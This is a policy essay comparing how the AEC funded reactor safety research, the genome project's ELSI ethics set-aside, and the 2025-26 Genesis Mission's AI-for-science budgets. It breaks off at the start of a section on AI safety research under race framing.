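Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, attributes the 1954 law more to a fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union than to any shortage of energy. Thomas Murray, a member of the Commission, had warned of a "nuclear power race" a year earlier. Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulating reactors. The NRC paid for his books but, he writes, left the conclusions to him, and they are critical enough to make that believable.

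Officials knew that an accident could ruin the new industry, but they also feared that strict rules would scare off investors. In 1956 a group of electric companies asked to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit. The Commission's outside safety advisers said they had too little information to be sure it wouldn't endanger the public. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant flow and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was injured.

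By then utilities were buying reactors in large numbers, with orders rising from four in 1965 to 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants were several times larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff who reviewed applications and inspected plants grew by about half, while their caseload grew by about 600%.

### The money for emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must refill the core within a minute or so, or the fuel will overheat and may melt. The Atomic Energy Commission had long counted on the containment, the thick building around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity if the fuel melted. In 1967 a task force concluded that a melted core might break through it. The public's protection now depended on the emergency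 cooling, which nobody had tested under conditions close to a real accident.

The Commission was planning such a test in Idaho, in which engineers would break a small reactor's cooling pipe on purpose. In 1967 the contractor expected to start tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the Commission expected them to start in late 1974. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, blames the delay on the contractor's weak management, a change in the aim of the tests, strict quality rules for parts, and a shortage of money.

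The shortage was partly the Commission's own choice. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development division, controlled both the safety research and the breeder reactor programme. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. A breeder turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium, and can make more fuel than it burns. The Commission and its supporters in Congress expected breeders to provide almost unlimited energy. Shaw had to show that breeders would be safe, and when budgets tightened he cut safety research on ordinary reactors and spent more on breeder safety.

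| Money for | Period | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research on ordinary reactors | Each year, mid-1960s | Over 30 |
| Safety research on ordinary reactors | Each year, 1968–71 | About 23 |
| Safety research on breeders | Budget year 1969 | 5.2 |
| Safety research on breeders | Budget year 1970 | 7 |
| Extra that a senior official thought ordinary-reactor safety needed | 1971 | 30–40 |
| Extra that the budget office granted for it | 1971 | 2 |
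| Extra that President Nixon announced for the breeder | 1971 | 50 |

After inflation, the money for ordinary reactors fell by more than a third while utilities were building dozens of them. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) cites Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, who found that the Commission also diverted or failed to spend $12 million of its safety money between 1965 and 1968, or 8.5% of what Congress had voted.

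The President's budget office asked why safety research should grow when the Commission was already licensing reactors as safe. The question was hard to answer because any strong argument for the research was also an argument against the licences. An agency that only regulated reactors could have admitted its doubts more easily.

### June 1971

Late in 1970, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. In four tests, steam pressure forced about 90% of the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the results from the public until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971, and at first withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The laboratory had already taken the model apart to build a better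 one, and budget cuts threatened the jobs of eight of the twelve researchers doing this work.

On 4 June Nixon told Congress that the breeder reactor was "our best hope today" for meeting the demand for clean energy, and he committed the government to demonstrating one by 1980. The New Republic reported that his extra $50 million doubled the existing budget and brought federal support to about $130 million. The Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, expected the plant to cost between $400 million and $500 million.

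Walker thinks the Commission hurried to settle the cooling question partly to protect support for the breeder reactor. That same month it issued interim safety rules before its task force had finished its study. The rules allowed the metal tubes that hold the fuel to reach 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident. In June the Commission cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where such tubes had begun to swell and burst hundreds of degrees below that limit. William Cottrell, who directed the laboratory's safety research, protested that nobody really knew what would happen inside a reactor that lost its cooling water.

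### The Commission's scientists testify

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), challenged the interim rules when individual plants applied for licences. The Commission decided to deal with the question once, in national hearings that began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The group's main questioner, Daniel Ford, was an economics graduate who had never studied physics at college. He and the physicist Henry Kendall had visited Oak Ridge before the hearings and were surprised to find that its experts largely agreed with them.

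Several of the Commission's own people then said so in public:

- Morris Rosen, who headed a branch that reviewed reactor systems, had argued against the approach before the Commission adopted it. The Commission moved him to an advisory post in January 1972.
- P. L. Rittenhouse, whose fuel experiments the Commission had cancelled, said that many colleagues shared his doubts and read out 28 names.
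- Stephen Hanauer, who led the task force behind the rules, admitted that a colleague who thought part of them too lax understood that part better than he did.
- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, said his laboratory had been forced to cut almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors.

Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but argued that reports should include facts and omit speculation, which is a reasonable rule for a technical report. Haire, however, testified that Shaw's office wanted to avoid public questions about nuclear safety. Haire later lost his post, officially for reasons unrelated to his testimony. Primack and von Hippel sided with the critics, but most of their evidence comes from the hearing transcripts and the Commission's own memos.

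In the Commission's defence, James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, had asked Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, to make sure his staff gave their views without reservation. Walker points out that the Idaho model had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors have two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. Other tests had matched the predictions. The Commission's rules also assumed a very severe pipe break, and it could order plants to run at reduced power. Its regulators had often overruled the industry, for example by refusing to let companies build reactors inside cities. Walker concludes that the cooling problem could be solved and that the Commission did itself the most harm by trying to hide it.

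Later evidence supports the engineers. In December 1978 the Idaho test reactor finally underwent a loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in place. The emergency cooling worked, and the fuel stayed cooler than predicted. But about 70 American power reactors were already running by then. The Commission turned out to be right, but it had lacked the evidence to know that. In autumn 1972, during the hearings, it had told local licensing boards to disregard the issue and proceed with 17 new plants. Its final rules, in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit by only 100°F.

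Weinberg had told Schlesinger that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments, and complained that the Commission should have involved its laboratories in writing the rules. According to the Children's Museum of Oak Ridge, the Nixon administration fired him in 1973, after 18 years as director. An obituary, *Alvin M. Weinberg, 91; Pioneer in Nuclear Science*, lists his interest in safety among the causes. Weinberg recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who backed the breeder, had told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. But Weinberg had also championed a rival design, the molten salt reactor, so his support for safety research may not have been the only reason he was fired.

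### Separating the promoter from the regulator

In May 1973 a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of ordinary reactors away from Shaw and gave it to a separate director. A senator had proposed the same change a year earlier, but Schlesinger had backed Shaw. Ray got Shaw to resign a few weeks later. The trade press reported that safety researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets".

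Congress went further in 1974 and split the Commission into the NRC, which would regulate, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which would develop new technology and later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics had said that the Commission could not be trusted to regulate the technology it was promoting. Nixon wanted a new agency for almost the opposite reason. After the Arab oil embargo, he hoped it would license reactors faster. The Act also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the people developing reactors to pay for experiments.

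Separation didn't prevent the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps worked, but the operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling, and about half the core melted. At a congressional hearing, one legislator called a presidential commission's report on the accident a "striking indictment" of the industry and the NRC. Years of argument about the largest possible pipe break had drawn attention away from small leaks and human error. A 1975 NRC study had identified both as serious risks, but regulators had done little in response.

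### The end of the breeder

The demonstration breeder was planned for a site on the Clinch River, near Oak Ridge. Its estimated cost rose from $400–500 million in 1971 to more than $3 billion by 1981. Uranium had turned out to be plentiful, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters had expected. President Carter had tried to cancel the project because he feared that breeders would spread plutonium that countries could use in weapons. In October 1983 the Senate refused to keep funding it, and the project ended before the reactor was built. The Commission had moved safety money away from the reactors the country still uses to breeders, which the country never built commercially.

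### The genome project's fixed share

James Watson, the critic of the NCI's cancer centres, became the first head of the NIH's part of the genome project in 1988. Answering a reporter at a press conference, he promised on the spot to spend 3 to 5% of its budget on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics, and the programme took that name. Congress wrote a 5% share into law in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, set aside 3% of its own genome budget, mostly for education and policy analysis. The NIH programme outlasted the project, and ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports that it received $23.5 million in 2023. The 5% applies only to the money that the NIH genome institute gives to outside researchers.

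Most of the programme's money went to scholars as investigator-initiated grants, which were a good way to support research. A working group of outside experts also advised the two agencies on policy, but it had no authority to make any agency follow its advice.

ELSI-funded researchers studied how doctors should offer tests for inherited diseases, how to keep genetic information private, and how insurers and employers might misuse it. In 1995 the working group helped draw up recommendations on genetic discrimination in health insurance. A 1996 law barred group health insurers from treating a genetic test result alone as an existing illness. In 2008, thirteen years after the first such bill was introduced, Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers more generally. Patients' groups and Watson's successor, Francis Collins, campaigned for the ban, so the research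 deserves only part of the credit.

Critics doubted that the programme could change much. Hanna (1995) cautions at the start of *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program: A Missed Opportunity?* that ELSI "is not a guarantee that all is well". Benowitz's *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* reports that Paul Billings of Stanford thought the programme had failed to create a "regulatory arena". The Joint NIH/DOE Committee, which the two agencies set up to evaluate the programme, had similar doubts about its working group. The committee found that the group's duties were too broad for any single body and that, as a subcommittee of the genome programme's advisers, it ranked too low to make national policy. The group's chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after disputes about its budget and independence. The agencies then disbanded the group,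 and a new committee advised the health secretary on genetic testing.

Defenders of ELSI could point to its growing influence. Hoke, in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*, reported that decision-makers were paying more attention as the first results came in. Benowitz found that research institutions were setting up their own ethics committees, partly on ELSI's model. It is also fair to question why a grants programme should have had regulatory power, since nobody had elected the scholars or made them responsible for the consequences. None of this answers the complaint about independence, because the institute that ran the sequencing also awarded the ethics grants.

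### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. The public project, which had been aiming for 2005, brought its schedule forward, and the two sides published their drafts in the same week of February 2001. Although they were rivals, they had also tried privately to work together.

Funding for the ethics programme rose during the race to sequence the genome because it was a fixed share of the genome institute's budget, which grew from about $218 million in 1998 to $308 million in 2001.

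The project still broke a promise to its DNA donors. In 1996 the two agencies issued guidance on consent, partly because some earlier donors had been laboratory staff whose identities were easy to guess. New volunteers then gave blood at Roswell Park, the cancer centre in Buffalo, on the understanding that the final sequence would combine many people's DNA. Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), which drew on more than 100 documents from the project's archive, found that nearly 75% of the 2001 draft came from one man, known only as RP11. Undark's *The Perverse Legacy of Participation in Human Genomic Research*, an opinion article, says this contradicted the consent form he had signed. The hospital's ethics board decided not to tell him or the other donors.

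The race is a likely reason that one man's DNA came to dominate, because laboratories in a hurry had good reason to keep using a high-quality sample that was ready. This has not been proven, and the scientists involved disagree about how it happened. Celera had a similar problem. Venter revealed in 2002 that much of the company's sequence came from his own DNA, although Celera had described its donors as anonymous.

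The ethics programme could pay scholars to study consent, but it could not stop the laboratories from using the sample or make the hospital contact its donors. Specialists had known for years that most of the sequence came from a single donor, but the public did not learn how that had happened until journalists explained it 23 years after the draft.

### Money, bad news and the power to say no

A fixed share would have only partly helped the Atomic Energy Commission's safety researchers. It would have made it harder to divert money as Gillette described, but it would not have stopped Shaw from moving funds to the breeder, because research on breeder safety also counts as safety research. A set-aside still lets money move within the category it names, as when cancer funds labelled "prevention" largely bypassed smoking.

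A fixed percentage also can't show how much work a problem needs. In 1971 the official who asked for $30–40 million wanted to more than double spending on ordinary reactors because a test had just gone wrong. Five per cent may be more than ethics research needs in one year and far less than safety research needs in another.

The genome project's ELSI set-aside has lasted for more than thirty years, but it was easier to sustain because the sums were small, Congress had fixed the share by law, and few of the findings threatened the project's timetable. Research that might have forced utilities to run billion-dollar power stations at reduced output would have met more opposition. ELSI's survival is therefore weak evidence that a set-aside can protect research whose results might delay the mission.

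Control over publication harmed reactor safety more than the size of the budget did. The Idaho laboratory discovered the cooling problem while its funds were shrinking, but it needed approval from Shaw's office to publish its reports. In 1972 the Commission also refused to release its outside safety advisers' review of the interim rules. Those advisers gave their advice by letter, as the NRC describes, and began to meet in public only in 1973. Kendall, whose salary came from MIT, told the hearings that the Oak Ridge scientists knew more than he did but that he was in a better position to be heard. ELSI's scholars had much the same freedom, since most of them worked at universities and could publish without the genome project's permission.

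Safety and ethics researchers need both the freedom to publish and someone who is obliged to act on their findings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own research budget and can refuse a licence, so its researchers can affect decisions in a way that the Idaho reactor engineers and the genome project's ethics scholars could not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models from inside a standards agency but has no licensing power.

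Separate agencies still depend on politicians for their money and their rules. In 1998 senators threatened the NRC with a large budget cut because they thought it was burdening the industry. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues recall that period as the agency's "near-death experience" in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a 2026 history of attempts to reform the NRC. The agency came under pressure again in 2025, when President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of its rules, as quoted in Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. Longstreth and colleagues find that the current reforms are making the agency more efficient, but warn that badly targeted changes would undermine public confidence.

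## The Genesis Mission and the race for AI, 2025–2026

On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and described the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI. The programme has a goal and a rival, as Apollo did. But Kennedy asked Congress for money in the same speech in which he proposed the Moon landing, whereas the American Institute of Physics reported that Trump's order committed none. Money for the mission's first year has come mostly from existing science budgets, with help from companies.

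### The platform and the 26 challenges

Trump put the Department of Energy in charge. It runs 17 national laboratories, several dating from the Manhattan Project, with some of the world's fastest supercomputers, as well as particle accelerators and decades of measurements. The order required the department to combine these into one platform for doing science with AI. In a typical use, an AI model trained on the laboratories' data would propose a new material, a supercomputer would simulate it, and a robotic laboratory would make and test it. The results would then go back into the model. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

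In December 2025 the Department of Energy awarded $320 million for parts of the Genesis Mission. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) lists a shared computing service called the American Science Cloud, a consortium to build scientific AI models, and 14 projects on robotics and automated laboratories.

The department published 26 challenges for the platform in February 2026. Dan Turner-Evans of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found that the challenges came largely from projects already under way at the laboratories. The table shows five of the challenges, with the targets he lists.

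| Challenge | Target | Who would have to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | At least twice as fast to deliver, with operating costs cut by more than half | Electric companies and the NRC |
| Electricity grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster, cost and reliability at least 10% better | Electric companies and grid operators |
| Safety paperwork at nuclear weapons sites | Half the time | The department |
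| Old nuclear records | Eight decades of paper made digital | The department |
| Physics "from Quarks to the Cosmos" | No number | Physicists |

The two jobs the department can do for itself come closest to the conditions that Apollo and Warp Speed met, though few people would call digitising records a moonshot. The power station and grid targets are clear enough to check, but missing them could have little to do with AI, because licensing, construction and the habits of electric companies also determine how fast anyone builds a reactor. Several other challenges concern nuclear weapons, including one to shorten the time between designing a new weapon and producing it. Scientific American notes that most public descriptions of the mission emphasise the science instead.

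The mission's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7% growth a year. There is no agreed unit for measuring this. Counting papers would not work, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain discoveries. Scientists will also use commercial AI whatever the department does, so their productivity could double without Genesis contributing much.

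### The first year

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to teams willing to work on the challenges. The Department of Energy set two sizes of award:

- Phase I: $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months
- Phase II: $6 million to $15 million over three years

The department received more than 5,000 applications, the largest response to a funding call in its history, and in July it selected 278, fewer than 6% of them. If each application took one person a month to write, applicants spent more than 400 person-years on the competition, nearly all of it on proposals that failed. Budget tables don't include this work, although some of the unsuccessful applicants will have reused their ideas elsewhere.

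According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. Selection does not commit the department to fund a project, since it can still withdraw during negotiations.

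By October the total had reached 297, including twelve new Phase II awards worth $159 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the new awards, including one in which Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer model of its experimental fusion device so that engineers can try out ways of running it. In another, the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that the department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers that month.

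All of this measures activity, and most of the projects had been running for only a few months by the mission's first anniversary, so nobody could yet know whether they had made science faster. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and head of the mission, said a huge effort was still needed just to get existing datasets into a form that AI can use.

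### How much of the money is new

The sums announced for Genesis total well over $7 billion, but Congress has appropriated little of that specifically for the mission. The rows below overlap because part of the $265 million paid for the first two items.

| Sum | What it consists of | New money? |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million for the platform, December 2025 | Mostly the department's regular budget | Mostly not |
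| $293 million for the challenges, March 2026 | Mostly the department's regular budget | Mostly not |
| $265 million from the tax and spending law of July 2025 | $150 million for civilian science with AI and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency | Yes, but Congress voted it before the mission existed |
| More than $5 billion from federal agencies, July 2026 | Research awards, future calls for proposals, datasets and facilities | Some, but the agencies gave no breakdown |
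| $2.5 billion from companies, by November 2026 | Computing time, access to AI models and similar help | Yes, but largely in kind |

The $5 billion in "commitments" includes datasets and facilities the agencies already had. UIDP's *3-Minute Read* (2026), a briefing from an association that brings universities and companies together, explains this and puts the word in quotation marks. Headlines such as *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) gave only the total. AIP reported in July that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion later, which Congress would first have to approve.

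Companies' contributions are new to the government, but they are hard to value. Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. A company can value such a gift at list price, although supplying it costs less and unused credits cost almost nothing. Scientists still benefit if they get access to better models than their grants could pay for. Companies benefit too, because members of the mission's consortium gain access to the department's data and expertise, and scientists who learn on one company's model may later pay for it. Gil said that the consortium had grown to about 70 organisations by November.

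The $265 million is the only sum in the table that Congress voted specifically for AI, and it equals about 5% of the $5 billion. By contrast, the NCI's spending rose by more than 60% in the first full budget year after Nixon asked for a concentrated effort on cancer in 1971.

### Who paid inside the Department of Energy

A mission that gets little new money has to take money from other work. The Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research, is the largest American funder of the physical sciences. Its scientists began to worry in the week the mission started, when the department announced a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. *DOE boost for AI, fusion could squeeze basic research* (Cho, 2025) reported in *Science* that observers feared the Office of Science would shrink and keep only the subjects the White House did not favour. In March 2026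 the office merged its nuclear physics and particle physics programmes. According to *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers*, all the physicists who spoke to *Science* about the merger expected cuts to help pay for Genesis, although one thought the office was mainly coping with the loss of staff.

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost appeared in April, when the Biophysical Society's member newsletter, *BPS in the Beltway* (2026), reported that the office would redirect about 10% of its existing research budgets to Genesis. That share applies only to research, not to the office's whole budget of $8.4 billion, much of which goes on building and running large machines. The $293 million call is about 3.5% of the whole budget. It would be 10% of $2.9 billion, a plausible figure for research alone, since research takes about 35% of the particle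 physics budget.

Nuclear physicists reported the worst losses. Congress had given their programme a record $866 million for 2026, 5% more than the year before. But in March the leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics wrote to Congress that the department planned to cut most of the field's research budgets by a third. Their letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, warns that this would end funding for more than a third of university research groups. According to the letter, the department planned the cuts because Congress had asked it to give priority to running the field's accelerators and had provided no separate money for Genesis.

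The physicists did not estimate how much of the cut each cause explained, but the budget figures allow a rough estimate. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026), a presentation by the official who runs the merged programme, puts research at 23% of the nuclear physics budget, or about $199 million, with 57% for running the accelerators and 20% for construction. If the department took the same 10% of research money from every field, Genesis would account for less than a third of a one-third cut. Most of the loss would then come from the accelerators and from the Electron-Ion Collider, a new machine the department expects to cost between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion. This estimate would be wrong if nuclear physics had to contribute more than its share, and the department has not published the split.

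In an interview published on 20 November 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Some evidence supports him. In March, ten days after it opened the Genesis competition, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $320 million for 217 ordinary projects in fields that included nuclear and particle physics. This shows that normal grants continued, but not whether there were fewer of them than before. Some evidence also supports the critics. IFP, which wants Congress to fund the mission, also found that most of the mission's money came out of the department's regular budget.

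Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diversion. The nuclear physics programme took part in the Genesis competition, so physicists could win some of the money back. One of the October awards went to a team led by MIT that calculates how quarks bind together. Physicists who win these awards are still doing physics, but they have to use AI, find partners in other sectors, and compete again for a larger award when Phase I ends after nine months. Schmidt and his critics had a similar argument in 1974 about whether grants from the cancer institute had replaced ordinary biology or merely renamed it.

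Myers's research on NIH competitions suggests that many scientists will relabel their existing work as AI research. A Phase I award offers at most $750,000, less than a fifth of what he estimated it takes to shift a scientist's work substantially. Most winners will therefore be people who already use AI or can describe their existing work as if they did. This limits the damage to other fields, but also how much the mission can change what scientists do. Counting new and renewed grants in each field before and after March 2026 would show which fields have lost most.

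### The 2027 budget

The administration asked Congress for deep cuts to most science agencies for 2027. The first figure comes from Liu's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026), and the rest come from AIP's *The Week of April 20, 2026* (2026).

| Agency | Change requested for 2027 |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | −55% |
| NASA's science programmes | −46% |
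| US Geological Survey | −37% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI | −28% |
| National Institutes of Health | −13% |
| Department of Energy's Office of Science | −13% |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons | +12% |

The administration's request would have cut the budget of the NSF, which pays for basic research in almost every field outside medicine, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. At the Department of Energy, it would have provided $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office and cut the Office of Science by 13%, or about $1.1 billion. The new office would have gained roughly as much as the Office of Science lost, although some of the change may only reflect programmes changing offices.

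Environmental research would have lost the most. AIP reported that the request would end the Office of Science's funding for research on atmospheric systems, close a facility that measures clouds and sunlight, and cut climate and environmental modelling by 76%. The remaining work would focus on AI and Genesis. The request would deliberately crowd out other research, since officials would be choosing which subjects lost funding to the mission.

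But Genesis is not the main reason for the cuts. The administration had already asked to cut the NSF by more than half for 2026, six months before it launched the mission. Congress refused and gave the NSF $8.8 billion, the same as in 2025. Without Genesis, the administration would probably have proposed much the same cuts for 2027, but given a smaller share of the remaining money to AI.

Congress has so far rejected both halves of the plan. Neither the House nor the Senate agreed to the $1.2 billion office, Wilkinson reports. In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed capping Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million, spread over three existing offices. With no final budget, agencies are operating at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael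 Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

Scientists have lost grants even where Congress protected the budget. Staff in one unit of the NSF learned from a memo of 18 June that the unit's budget for the year would be 30% below its 2025 level of about $260 million. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* reports that the agency's total research budget had fallen by only $220 million, but that by mid-June it had made only an eighth as many new grants as by the same date in 2025. The insiders blamed an initiative that appears to be the NSF's own, so this is better evidence of a general shift towards favoured technologies than of an effect of Genesis. In August, *Nature* reported that the agency was on course to issue its fewest new grants in forty years (Garisto,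 2026, *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades*).

### Is the race a good argument?

Gil's case for the mission is mostly about China. At a Washington think tank in April, he asked how fast America's rivals were moving and said that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time". He worries about "strategic surprise", meaning that a rival might do something with AI from which the United States could not recover. This concern has some basis. IFP notes that China recently overtook the United States in conventional supercomputing, a field the Department of Energy had long led, and Gil says the department has too little computing power for AI.

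But if the goal is to move faster than China, the administration's budget is hard to understand. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis competition but pointed out that the administration was also asking to cut the NSF by 55%. The NSF supported much of the early research behind today's AI, and it pays for graduate students, whom a country short of researchers needs. It awarded 2,599 graduate fellowships in 2026, the most in its history and up from 1,500 the year before. But an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that his department had limited its intake of research scholars for lack of money. That limit began in 2024, so the present cuts cannot have caused it, though they make it harder to lift.

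Turner-Evans objects instead that the Manhattan Project had one goal and Genesis has 26. He also thinks the department is trying both to build a general platform for scientists and to solve particular problems, and that it should decide which matters more. He recommends choosing a handful of numerical goals in areas where the government has something companies lack, such as basic science, classified research and coordination of the electricity grid. The Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* agrees that 26 is too many for a moonshot.

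His advice would make it easier to tell whether the programme had worked. It would also be politically difficult, as he acknowledges, because a shorter list would leave some national laboratories with less, and members of Congress defend the laboratories in their states. A long list could also be justified, because when nobody knows which problems AI will help with, many small projects may reveal more than a few large ones. Foray and his co-authors recommended diversity for that reason. If the department keeps a long list on those grounds, it should describe Genesis as an exploration, and the Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison.

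Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the contest is a sprint. In a research memo that Liu describes, he argues that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its research and industry, which may not be the country with the best models. Spreading a technology takes skilled people, infrastructure and links between universities and companies.

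Ding set out the history behind this view in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who brought better machine tools into many industries. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers. The Japanese example fits the outcome of the Fifth Generation project.

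Gil and Ding disagree mainly about whether an early lead in AI will grow or fade. If AI systems can do much of the research needed to build their successors, the leader could pull ahead faster than others can copy. Ding's historical cases would then be a poor guide, because electricity and machine tools did not invent better versions of themselves. If the leader's advantage lasts only months, which country uses AI most widely will matter more. Neither view strongly supports the race as a reason for Genesis. Companies build the most advanced models, so a government that wanted a quick lead would look to them first. Ding's view favours the less dramatic parts of the programme, such as Gil's aim of training tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI, and it favours the NSF's budget even more.

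The race argument has not yet raised much money either. DARPA pointed to Japan and persuaded Congress within a year to fund Strategic Computing, whereas Gil has spent many months on Capitol Hill and says he has "no bigger priority" than Congress. One likely reason is that members of Congress can see companies already competing at their own expense.

### China and Europe

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest, though they put more weight on using it. The government's 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In January 2025 state investors set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for the AI industry. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is closer to what Ding recommends. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and scientific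 research is the first area it covers. Abroad, Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

The European Union also describes AI as a race, mostly to argue that it has not lost. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that "the AI race is far from being over" and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. About three-quarters of the money would come from private investors, and €20 billion of the total would go to very large computing centres. Europe's nearest equivalent to Genesis is much smaller. In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing, data and researchers for science with AI, with €107 million (about $124 million) for its pilot phase. That is roughly two-fifths of what the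 Department of Energy offered in its first Genesis competition.

These totals are a poor guide to who is ahead. The Chinese fund buys shares in companies, the European plan counts private money that investors may never spend, and the American figure includes datasets. Officials in all three places had a reason to announce the largest number they could.

### Private money

The biggest difference from 1971 is who pays for the technology. Few companies were developing cancer drugs then, so the NCI searched for drugs itself. Without government funding, much cancer research would not have happened.

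In AI, by contrast, companies are spending far more than the Genesis Mission provides. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they expected to spend about $500 billion between them on capital investment that year, most of it on data centres and equipment for AI. At that rate, they would spend $293 million, the total funding for the first Genesis competition, in about five hours, and the $5 billion in agency commitments in less than four days.

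Romer and Goolsbee worried that government programmes would bid up the wages of scarce researchers at the expense of private firms. Genesis is far too small to do that in AI. Companies are bidding up the price of researchers and chips, and the government has to compete with them, so each public dollar buys less than it would have a few years ago. The mission therefore mainly displaces other publicly funded science.

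It also makes it harder to judge what would have happened without Genesis. If scientists are much more productive in 2035, companies' general models will deserve a large share of the credit. Genesis will deserve credit only for work that companies would not have done, or would have done later. Companies already lead in scientific AI models and are moving into automated laboratories, so Turner-Evans thinks the department should be selective about building its own for the platform and might do more good by coordinating others.

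Data is the best candidate for public money, because a company that pays to collect it can rarely keep all the benefit. In 1971, the year of the National Cancer Act, Brookhaven National Laboratory began a public collection of three-dimensional protein structures, which became the Protein Data Bank. Half a century later, Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts those structures and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize. Scientists filled the collection one protein at a time, mostly on ordinary grants, and no one promised a result by a given year. Among the new Genesis projects, the enlarged RNA database in San Diego most resembles the Protein Data Bank.

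## AI safety research under race framing

The rivalry with China has brought the Genesis Mission little new money, but it can still affect how carefully companies and governments develop AI. Testing a model and studying how it might fail take time, computing power and skilled people that a developer could use to get ahead. Researchers have modelled this trade-off mathematically since 2013. The American and British governments have run AI safety bodies since 2023, and those bodies' budgets are some evidence of what happens to safety work when politicians describe AI as a race.

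### How a small lead makes a race dangerous

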